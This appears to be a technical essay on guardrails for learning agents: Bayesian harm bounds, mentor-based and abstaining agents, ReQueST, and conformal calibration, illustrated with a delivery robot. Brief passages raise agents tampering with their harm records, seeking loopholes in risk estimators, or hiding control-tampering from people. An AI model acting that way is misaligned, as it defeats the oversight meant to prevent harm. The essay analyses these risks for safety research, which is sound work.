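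Bengio and colleagues explain how a guardrail should use the posterior by describing a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine members put the risk of a trip at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 10. The average of their estimates is about 1 in 100, which is ten times too low if the worried member is right. The highest estimate is always at least as high as that of the member who is right.

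In practice, some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action, so a guardrail that took every theory into account would reject almost every action. The guardrail needs a plausibility cutoff below which it ignores a theory.

### When the data are independent

The simpler of the paper's two results assumes that all observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the prior gives the true theory nonzero probability, and no two theories make identical predictions about the data, then the true theory's posterior probability tends to 1, so from some point on it is the most probable theory.

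The guardrail then multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and uses the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and predicts harm with probability 10%, for a product of 0.06. A theory with a posterior of 0.2 has a larger product only if it predicts harm with probability above 30%. When the true theory is the most probable, any theory with a larger product must predict more harm, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

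The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes, and a company can't tell from its log whether it has reached that point. The theorem's assumptions also fail when an agent chooses its own actions. If the delivery robot never drives down Canal Street, two theories that differ only about Canal Street make the same predictions about everything in the log, and no amount of data from other streets will distinguish them.

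### Why the true theory stays plausible

For data that an agent chose, Bengio and colleagues prove something weaker. The true theory may never become the most probable one, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior,

$$W_t = \frac{1}{P(\tau^*\mid D_t)}$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $D_t$ the data after $t$ steps. When a new result $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives

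$$W_{t+1} = W_t\times\frac{\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D_t)\,P_\tau(z\mid D_t)}{P_{\tau^*}(z\mid D_t)}$$

The numerator is the learner's forecast probability of $z$, averaged over all theories, and the denominator is the true probability of $z$. To find the expected value of $W_{t+1}$, we multiply the fraction by the true probability of each possible result and add up the products. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the learner's forecast probabilities, which is at most 1. So $W$ never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

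Suppose the robot has two theories about Canal Street, with equal priors. The risk of harm per trip is 10% under the first and 50% under the second, and the second is true. $W$ starts at 2. A harmful trip raises the posterior of the true theory to 5/6, so $W$ falls to 1.2. A safe trip lowers the posterior to 5/14, so $W$ rises to 2.8. Each outcome happens half the time, so the average of $W$ after the trip is still 2.

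Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a bound that covers every step at once. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a stock whose price is $W$. If the price never rises on average, no trading strategy can make an expected profit. The chance that the price ever reaches 20 times its starting value can therefore be at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a trader could buy at the start, sell at that price and come out ahead on average. In general,

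$$\Pr\big[\,P(\tau^*\mid D_t)\ge\delta\,P(\tau^*)\ \text{ for all } t\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the posterior of the true theory has at least a 95% chance of never falling below a twentieth of its prior.

The guardrail now ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Since the total can't exceed 1, every theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in the set. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory therefore stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does,

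$$P(\text{harm}\mid \tau^*, x)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in S_t}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau, x)$$

for every action $x$ and every step $t$, where $S_t$ is the set of plausible theories.

### Why the agent's choices don't break the bound

The true probabilities cancel at each step separately, after the agent has picked its action but before the result is known. Whichever street the robot picks, the expected value of $W$ after the trip is no higher than its value before the trip. Even if the robot returns to Canal Street after a safe trip and avoids it after a harmful one, the average of $W$ is still 2. The company can check the results every night and stop whenever it likes.

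Like SafeOpt's bounds, this guardrail's bound covers all actions at once, so the winner's curse doesn't invalidate it. The guardrail relies on a prior, whereas SafeOpt relies on a limit on the function's complexity.

In *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to a wide range of statistical models and let each input depend in any way on the earlier data. They assume that the true model gives the right distribution of results for each input. This assumption can fail if someone chose the inputs using information missing from the log. For example, if an operator sends the robot down Canal Street only when a separate camera shows an empty road, the log will make the street look safer than it is.

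### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, which the agent can see. An unknown subset of the features is valuable, and an arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has. Each pull adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible subsets is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start.

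The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a single reward exceeds a fixed limit of about 4.1, the average reward one can expect from the best arm in this setup. The agent picks arms at random but favors those with a high expected reward, so it seeks the same high rewards that cause harm. Bengio and colleagues intended this as a model of cases where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

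To guarantee the bound with $\delta = 0.05$, the cutoff must satisfy

$$\alpha < \frac{0.05}{1{,}024}\approx 0.000049$$

At the first step, every theory has a posterior of 1/1,024, so all of them pass this cutoff. In one theory, all ten features are valuable, so an arm with three features has an average reward of 3 and a 13% chance of exploding. If the threshold for rejecting an action is 10%, the guardrail rejects every arm with three or more features. In 57% of episodes, all ten arms have that many, and the episode ends before the agent pulls an arm. With a threshold of 1%, this happens in about 90% of episodes.

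The bandit is dangerous, since a randomly chosen arm explodes on about 17% of pulls. But about half of all arms have a true risk below 10%, and the guardrail allows only about one in ten of those at the first step.

The guardrail relaxes slowly as evidence accumulates. When two theories differ by one point about an arm's average reward, a typical pull of that arm changes the odds between them by a factor of about 1.6. Once the true theory holds nearly all of the posterior, pushing such a rival below the cutoff takes about 20 pulls of arms on which the two differ, out of a maximum of 25 pulls.

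The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with various thresholds and cutoffs. One of them cheats by using the true theory.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate it uses | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True theory | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Average over all theories | None at low thresholds, many at high ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
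| Independent-data rule | Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Few | Low |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Highest in a large set | Few | Low, even at high thresholds |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Highest in a very small set | Many | Higher, until early explosions cut it short |

With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the plausible set did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. So in this experiment, the agent could do very little under the settings that come with a guarantee, and the settings that let it do more had no clear advantage over averaging.

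The agent was not safe at the 10% threshold even when it knew each action's risk perfectly. If every pull has a 10% chance of exploding, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. To keep that chance below 5%, the threshold has to be about 0.2% per pull. There is also a 5% chance that the true theory drops out of the set, so the total risk is up to 10% per episode.

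### Accurate on average, wrong about dangerous arms

A separate test measured how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, without a guardrail and without explosions ending the episode. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough in at least a fraction $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$ of cases. This bound is 95% at the cutoff computed above and falls to zero once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001.

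With larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this success came from arms that were not very dangerous. For arms whose true risk was 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually led the guardrail to underestimate the harm. A company that loosened the cutoff because of the good overall record would be relying on the cases where an error matters least.

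### Setting the cutoff without knowing the truth

In the bandit, every theory has the same prior, so the company knows the true theory's prior. Usually the company doesn't know that prior, because it doesn't know which theory is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced this kind of plausible set for learning from demonstrations, recommends setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the true theory's prior and leaves programmers to estimate that prior.

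The guardrail can avoid the estimate by keeping every theory whose posterior is at least $\delta$ times its prior. The true theory then stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$, however small its prior. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the same ratio of posterior to prior, and its proof also relies on a martingale and Ville's inequality.

This has a serious drawback for a guardrail. Before any data come in, the set contains every theory with a positive prior, including theories that make the most outlandish predictions of disaster. A theory stays in the set as long as the data don't count against it, so a theory that predicts disaster only from actions the agent never takes can stay forever. The set that Bengio and colleagues use is always finite and drops theories with very small posteriors, so it requires a guess about the true theory.

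The remaining failure probability can also be permanent. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. The true theory gives the actual result a probability of $\delta$, and its rival gives it a probability of 1. They make identical predictions about every later observation, so the true theory never recovers the posterior probability it lost from the first.

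### If the true theory is missing

None of this protects an agent whose prior gives the true theory zero probability. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with coin flips, but the same math applies to trips down a street. Suppose the true risk of harm on each trip is 50%, but the agent considers only two theories, 10% and 90%, with equal priors. A safe trip multiplies the odds in favor of the 10% theory by nine, and a harmful trip divides them by nine. Since safe and harmful trips are equally likely, the odds wander at random, and the agent becomes nearly certain of each theory in turn, infinitely often.

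After 100 trips, there is a 31% chance that the 90% theory has dropped below a cutoff of 0.00005. The guardrail then gives an upper bound of 10% when the risk is 50%. With more trips, the chance of this error rises toward one half.

A feedback loop adds to the problem, because the agent's actions determine which wrong theory fits best. Economists study this situation using the concept of Berk–Nash equilibrium, set out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In such an equilibrium, an agent acts optimally on its beliefs, and those beliefs are the best available fit to the data its own actions produce. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) shows that, for decisions over time, these beliefs minimize the distance between the model and reality, weighted by how often the agent encounters each situation. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022),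 the stable outcomes of many such learning processes are Berk–Nash equilibria.

Suppose all the robot's theories assume that rain doesn't affect the risk of harm. The true risk is 1 in 1,000 on dry days and 1 in 50 on wet days, and 4% of its trips are on wet days. The best-fitting theory puts the risk at about 1 in 570 for every trip. That is within the company's limit of 1 in 500, so with enough data the guardrail approves every wet trip, even though the true risk on those trips is ten times the limit. The overall harm rate matches the theory exactly, so checking that rate alone would not reveal the error. The log contains evidence of the error, but the learner can't use it because none of its theories allows the risk to depend on rain.

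A broader prior is more likely to include the true theory. But it also spreads the probability over more theories, which requires a lower cutoff and makes the guardrail more cautious.

### Getting the posterior right

With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. If the arms had 40 features, there would be about a trillion theories, and the cutoff would have to be below 0.00000000000005. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and to search for the most cautious plausible theory. They note that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

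In a forum post introducing the paper, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a coauthor agrees that obtaining such a Bayesian learner is the hard part, and describes the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Bengio is more optimistic in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, because the approximation can improve with more computing power, without requiring endless data. On that view, better AI hardware would make the guardrail safer. But more computing power only brings the estimate closer to the posterior, which can still be wrong about streets nobody has tried.

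Kirschner and colleagues partly address approximation errors. Their method keeps a theory in the set if it predicted the data at least $\delta$ times as well as a running forecast did. The forecast can come from any approximation of the posterior, as long as the learner makes it before seeing each result. A poor approximation predicts badly, which lowers the standard that theories have to meet and makes the set larger. The guarantee still holds, but the agent is more cautious.

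The guardrail still has to find the theory in the set that predicts the most harm, and if the search misses it, the estimate may be too low. The agent can make such errors matter more by choosing actions where they occur. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The theorem assumes the agent picks the action with the lowest exact bound, so it doesn't cover an agent that picks the action whose bound the neural network gets most wrong.

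### Caution without a limit

The theorem limits how often the guardrail underestimates harm, but nothing limits how much it overestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, because simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions even when they fit an arbitrarily large dataset.

A construction in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why. The paper studies models that predict how people will act, with a prior that favors theories that can be written as short computer programs. Any theory has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and different predictions afterward. If describing the twin takes ten extra bits, its prior is $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, of the original's. As long as the event doesn't happen, their predictions match, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at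 1/1,024.

For the delivery robot, the event could be its first trip across a particular bridge. The true theory treats the bridge like any other road, while its twin predicts that the trip will certainly end in an accident. If the true theory has a posterior of 50%, the twin has about 0.05%, which is ten times the cutoff in the bandit experiment. The guardrail therefore rejects the bridge, even after a million trips elsewhere. This is the hot stove effect, except that the false alarm comes entirely from the prior instead of a bad first experience.

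The robot won't run out of such events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event that hasn't happened yet gets more complex extremely slowly over time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Raising the cutoff would remove the twin, but it would also remove true theories with small posteriors. The company can't tell from the log whether a warning about the bridge is far-fetched or correct. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, which would give the robot evidence about the bridge that it didn't have to gather itself.

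### Harm and the record of harm

Because a harm model learns only from recorded harm, Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in what the record means. In one, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other it is 1 when the system records that harm has occurred. While the recording works, both theories give the same probability to every observation, so the observations don't change the prior odds between them. The learner therefore can't tell, even from a flawless record, that the variable refers to the harm itself.

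Suppose the robot detects collisions with a switch on its front bumper, and both theories have equal priors. They make the same predictions for 10,000 forward trips, so they remain equally probable. Then the agent proposes to reverse through a crowd, which would hit someone half the time. The theory about real harm puts the risk at 50%, while the theory about recorded harm puts it at zero because there is no switch at the back. Averaging the two gives 25%, but a guardrail that uses the highest plausible estimate gets 50%.

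This works only until the recording first fails. If the robot reverses through crowds, the log shows no harm, and each trip halves the odds of the theory about real harm. After 15 such trips, that theory falls below the cutoff of 0.000049, and the guardrail treats reversing as safe. The theorem no longer applies, because the data no longer come from the theory that the company cares about. So the guardrail has to stop the first trip, which it can do if the cutoff is low enough and at least one plausible theory counts the unrecorded collision as harm.

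The same argument applies to an agent that deliberately tampers with the record. If the theory about real harm classifies tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. But if an attempt gets past the guardrail, it produces data that make the next attempt look safer.

### Keeping deployment out of the training data

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* became part of a larger proposal for Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. If the model gives a situation a probability of practically zero, its estimate of the harm in that situation is undefined or unreliable, so the proposed guardrail can also reject questions whose premise is that improbable.

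*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that a filter can't reliably block all harmful prompts to a more powerful system. It also questions the point of using an untrusted system if the guardrail has to be just as intelligent. In the bandit experiment, the agent and the guardrail are equally intelligent because they share the same posterior, which the agent uses to look for reward and the guardrail uses to look for danger. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a guardrail would work on an agent that understands the world better than the guardrail does.

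*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes how the predictor learns by training it on a fixed dataset and never feeding the consequences of its answers back into the same training run. This is meant to avoid rewarding the predictor for steering the world toward particular outcomes. It also addresses a concern in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) that an AI adviser's predictions can change the outcomes they are about. The predictor can still estimate the effects of giving an answer, and the guardrail withholds the answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much.

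Their theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a specified harm too far despite the guardrail. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, but they acknowledge that neither can be computed directly.

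This theorem measures safety against the posterior, not the real world, which is its most important limitation for an agent that learns about harm from its own experience. If the dataset contains too little about Canal Street and the posterior rates it as safe, a predictor that agrees with the posterior counts as accurate. The same error can repeat on every trip without any coordination. The wider safety argument also assumes, separately from the theorem, that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. In the bandit experiment, acceptable risks did add up to an unacceptable one for the cheating guardrail at the 10% threshold.

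The design allows a later training run to use deployment records as ordinary data. A company that did this with its delivery robots would still train each new model on trips the previous guardrail had approved, so the feedback loop would repeat once per training run instead of once per night.

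## Agents that abstain, ask a person or query imagined behavior

The Bayesian guardrail can stop a robot's first dangerous trip only if one of its plausible theories already predicts the danger. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent without such a theory must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can find out which only by trying one. To avoid the bad action reliably, it needs information from outside its own trials. Researchers have supplied this information by giving the agent a limit on how quickly danger grows with unfamiliarity, by having a person act when the agent asks, and by having a person label imagined accidents generated by a computer.

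### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* models an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either commits (follows that policy) or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The distance $\|x\|$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The policy earns a positive reward at the origin, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

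Many bandit algorithms start by trying every action at least once. That makes sense if losses are bounded, because later gains can make up for a bad first try. Here it can be ruinous. Suppose committing earns $1 - L\|x\|$, and very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever the situation, then has an infinite expected loss from that round alone. Waiting a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, and neither does committing with a small fixed probability. (An infinite average distance is an extreme assumption. If the average is finite, the expected loss from one blind commit is at most $L$ times that average, which may still be large.)

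If every situation is very far from the origin, the agent can't tell whether committing always earns 1 or always causes a huge loss. No algorithm does well in both cases, so the safe choice is to abstain every time.

The paper's algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps an average reward $\hat\mu$ for each cube. Inside a cube, the agent commits unless

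$$\hat\mu + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

where $\gamma(k)$ is the margin of error after $k$ commits in that cube, and the last term allows for differences within the cube. So the agent is optimistic inside the ball. It gives up on a cube only when even a favorable reading of the evidence is negative.

This protects the agent from the hot stove effect, since one unlucky result isn't enough to make it stay away. But it also means the agent does more harm before it stops. Over a million rounds, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the agent will commit more than 100 times in a cube where committing loses 1 on average before it gives up there. It still learns about danger by causing harm, and the ball only limits the expected harm from each commit. With $L=1$, the expected loss from a single commit inside the ball is at most about 14 times the largest possible gain. Outside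 the ball, the agent never tries anything, so it never corrects a false alarm there.

The expected regret per round is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}}\,(L+\sigma^2) + q$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $q$ is the share of situations outside the ball. Both terms tend to zero as $T$ grows. The theorem assumes that situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the algorithm knows $L$, $\sigma$ and $T$.

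This bound can take a very long time to become useful. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most 1 per round from the start. If the bound's constants equal 1, situations have two features and no situations fall outside the ball, the bound drops below 1 per round only after about $10^{20}$ rounds.

I would not lean on the guarantee for injuries, whatever the horizon.

The ball grows with $T$ because a larger loss is acceptable over a longer run, and the paper acknowledges that any error in its model becomes acceptable if the run is long enough. But an injury is just as serious when the robot has more deliveries left to make.

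The outside information here is the limit $L$ and the knowledge that abstaining is safe. If danger rises more abruptly than $L$ allows, a junction that looks almost familiar can do far more damage than the ball should allow. Abstaining also isn't always safe, since the delivery robot can decline an order but can't safely stop halfway across a road.

### What other methods take for granted

*Learning When Not to Learn* groups earlier work on safe exploration by the assumption each method uses to avoid the Heaven or Hell problem. Some methods assume that the agent knows the exact safety constraint in advance, so it doesn't have to learn what is dangerous. Others assume that the agent has a fallback action that satisfies the constraint by a known margin, and that no single step can violate the constraint by more than a known amount.

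Those two assumptions let an agent explore recklessly on some steps. Suppose the fallback uses 60% of the allowed harm per step, and the worst possible step uses ten times the allowance. The agent can then take any action on about 4% of steps and stay within the allowance on average. If a single step can do unlimited harm, that share falls to zero. The abstaining agent relies on a limit on how quickly rewards fall with distance instead of a limit on harm per step.

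In a further group of methods, the agent asks a mentor for help. Most learning theory includes no such help and assumes, sometimes implicitly, that every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues point out that some of this theory compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current state. By that standard, a robot that has wrecked itself performs perfectly, because no action could improve its position.

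### A mentor who goes first

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduces an idealized Bayesian agent that can hand control to a mentor, such as a human operator. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined posterior probability reaches $\beta$. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models.

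To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Values range from 0 to 1. For example, if the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent asks with probability 20%.

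Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. They give no rate for either, so the mentor can't tell from the theorem how many requests to expect.

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For an event $E$, the probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause it is at most

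$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world. The number $c_E$ compares that prior with the prior of a twin world, which is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. By the same argument as for the guardrail, a high enough $\beta$ very probably keeps the twin among the agent's models until then, so any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero.

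The same kind of twin made the guardrail reject a harmless bridge. Here it is useful because the agent can defer to an operator. It does so when every available action might be the first of its kind, since every plan is then worth zero. Once the operator has driven the robot across the bridge, crossing it is no longer unprecedented, which corrects a false alarm that the robot would never have tested itself.

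But this requires extreme pessimism. If the true world has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the twin's prior is a thousandth of that, $\beta$ must be at least 99.999999% to keep the probability below 1%. The agent also shares the guardrail's two main weaknesses, which are that the true world must be among its models and that the posterior is impractical to compute for a rich set of them.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

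*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the posterior with a measure of distance. In each round, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities for the actions the agent chooses is its chance of getting through the whole run. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only what a mentor does when asked.

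The first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks toward zero, there are worlds where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. With $L=1$, a wrong action adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 such mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

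The second theorem covers mentors whose behavior is simple enough to learn. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, and updates its predictions by occasionally asking the mentor at random. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor took the same action when asked earlier in a situation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

This limits the risk added by each mistake. If an action was right for the mentor in a situation at most $\varepsilon$ away, copying it here adds at most $L\varepsilon$ of risk. With $L=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent that departs from the mentor's choice 50 times adds at most 5 percentage points to the total risk. The algorithm uses a smaller $\varepsilon$ for longer runs, and both the total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help tend to zero as runs get longer.

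The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions change what happens next, including irreversibly. It proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when both start from the same place and the agent gets no second chance. The number of requests is of the order of

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

which Plaut and colleagues themselves call "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. With constants of 1, a million decisions would need about 100,000 requests if situations have two features, and about 530,000 if they have ten. An operator who has to help with every second decision might as well drive.

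### Whether a wrong harm model also prevents the request

Asking for help makes an agent safer only if it asks at the right times, and an agent whose harm model is wrong about Canal Street might also misjudge whether it needs help there.

In Cohen and Hutter's design, the robot uses the same posterior to plan and to decide when to ask its mentor for help. If all the models with appreciable probability wrongly rate Canal Street as harmless, the robot's worst-case value is high, the mentor seems to offer little improvement, and the robot drives on without asking. If those models all wrongly rate Harbour Street as dangerous, a mentor who uses it appears to do badly, so the robot also has no reason to ask about it. The theorems rule out the worst of these failures only when the true world is among the agent's models.

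Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train an agent to detect irreversible states, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to ask for help when it enters one. In simulated control tasks, their method needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. But the agent asks only when its learned detector flags a state, so it won't ask for help with dangers the detector misses. Even when the detector works, help arrives only after the object has fallen. That delay is acceptable when the agent drops a block, but not when it could injure a pedestrian.

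The distance rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use an estimate of harm. However certain a harm model's prediction about Canal Street might be, the robot asks a person when the street is far from every situation where it asked before. The robot's own uneventful trips don't count toward familiarity, so it won't stop asking because of a run of good luck.

The difficulty is now in measuring distance. If the robot's features leave out rain, wet Park Road is at distance zero from dry Park Road, and the rule never triggers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. A network's own uncertainty can fail to detect such situations, as with the hate-speech classifier that missed whole categories of examples. The random requests are a partial safeguard because no model can suppress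 them, but they seldom coincide with a rare situation.

All of these guarantees also depend on the mentor. Learning to match a mentor who has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe does little to make an agent safe. Cohen and Hutter have the mentor act instead of approving the agent's plans, because a person may not recognize that a complicated plan is dangerous, even though they would never have carried it out themselves.

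### Labels for accidents that never happened

A careful mentor's demonstrations leave out most of the behavior the mentor avoids. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that generates the missing cases. ReQueST first trains a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses that model to generate imagined behavior, has a person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a group of neural networks on the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied, and the agent acts for real only after that.

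The networks still choose their own training data, but now they can choose dangerous cases without anyone getting hurt. ReQueST looks for four kinds of behavior:

- behavior on which the networks disagree
- behavior with the highest predicted reward, where a mistake would be a missed danger
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, where a mistake would be a false alarm
- behavior unlike anything the person has labeled so far

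The third kind of agent, which queries imagined behavior, is unusual because it asks a person about the behavior it predicts is most harmful. A cautious agent acting in the real world never revisits that behavior.

In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST's networks recognized 100% of the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that queried only behavior in the training environment recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

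Those results were a proof of concept, showing that labels on imagined behavior are enough if the world model is accurate. A program stood in for the person and always gave the correct label. The researchers also hand-coded the rules of movement into the world model, and ReQueST could query any point on the map, even those the agent couldn't reach in one step. When the agent was tested from its original corner, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods.

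*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested queries about imagined behavior with real people and a learned world model. Contractors spent 160 hours steering through a simulated 3D arena where the task was to collect apples without falling off the edge. They spent another 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve of how well each one was going over time.

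Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which required more than 900 even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training came from mistakes the contractors made while exploring. But the finished agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

In one check, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with an unsafe state, leaving logs that contained no harm, then retrained the world model and collected new labels. The agent's safety didn't change significantly. People had given low scores to positions near the edge, so the agent learned to keep away without any example of a fall. This works only if the danger is visible before the harm happens. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until it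 lets go.

The method also assumes that people can recognize danger. Rahtz and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for current practical tasks, but they expect it to fail for future systems that tamper with their own controls in ways people can't detect.

For the delivery robot, the world model is the more immediate problem. Suppose it has learned from quiet streets that cyclists always brake in time. It will then generate clips of Canal Street in which the cyclist brakes, and a person watching them will correctly label every clip as safe. More labels would only make the harm model more confident. To correct the error, somebody has to record how cyclists behave on Canal Street, either from a vehicle driven by a careful person or from a lamppost camera.

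## Conformal policy control: calibrating on data from a trusted policy

A company that wants a bolder delivery robot usually has a more cautious one already at work. If the company accepts the harm the old robot causes, it can use that robot's way of acting as a reference policy and judge new behavior against the old robot's log. Conformal methods use this log to calculate how far a new policy may depart from the old one. Mentor methods also start from trusted behavior, but they need a person on call.

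### Intervals from ranked errors

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals that contain the true value with a stated probability. Suppose a model predicts how hard each trip will jolt the robot's load. The company sets aside 99 trips not used in training and records how far off the model was on each. The interval for the next trip is the model's prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest of these errors.

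If the next trip comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true jolt. This holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces wide intervals.

The argument requires the trips to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. But if the robot compares twenty routes and takes the one with the lowest predicted jolt, that prediction is likely to be too low (the winner's curse). The error on the chosen trip then tends to rank near the top, and the interval misses the actual jolt more than 10% of the time.

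### When the agent picks the test point

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure in protein engineering. An engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to propose a new protein that should be better than any of them. The researchers call the resulting mismatch feedback covariate shift. The training data are independent draws from one distribution, and the new test case comes from a second distribution that the training data determine. The relationship between a protein and its measured quality is the same in both distributions.

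Their correction gives each past observation a weight:

$$w_i \propto \frac{\tilde{p}(x_i;\,D_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

The denominator is the probability of case $x_i$ under the original distribution. The numerator is the probability that the agent would have proposed $x_i$ if it had trained on $D_i$, the dataset in which observation $i$ and the new case have swapped places. Ordinary importance weighting uses one new distribution for all observations, but here each observation has its own, because the agent's proposals depend on the data it trained on. The interval then uses a weighted ranking of the errors instead of an unweighted one.

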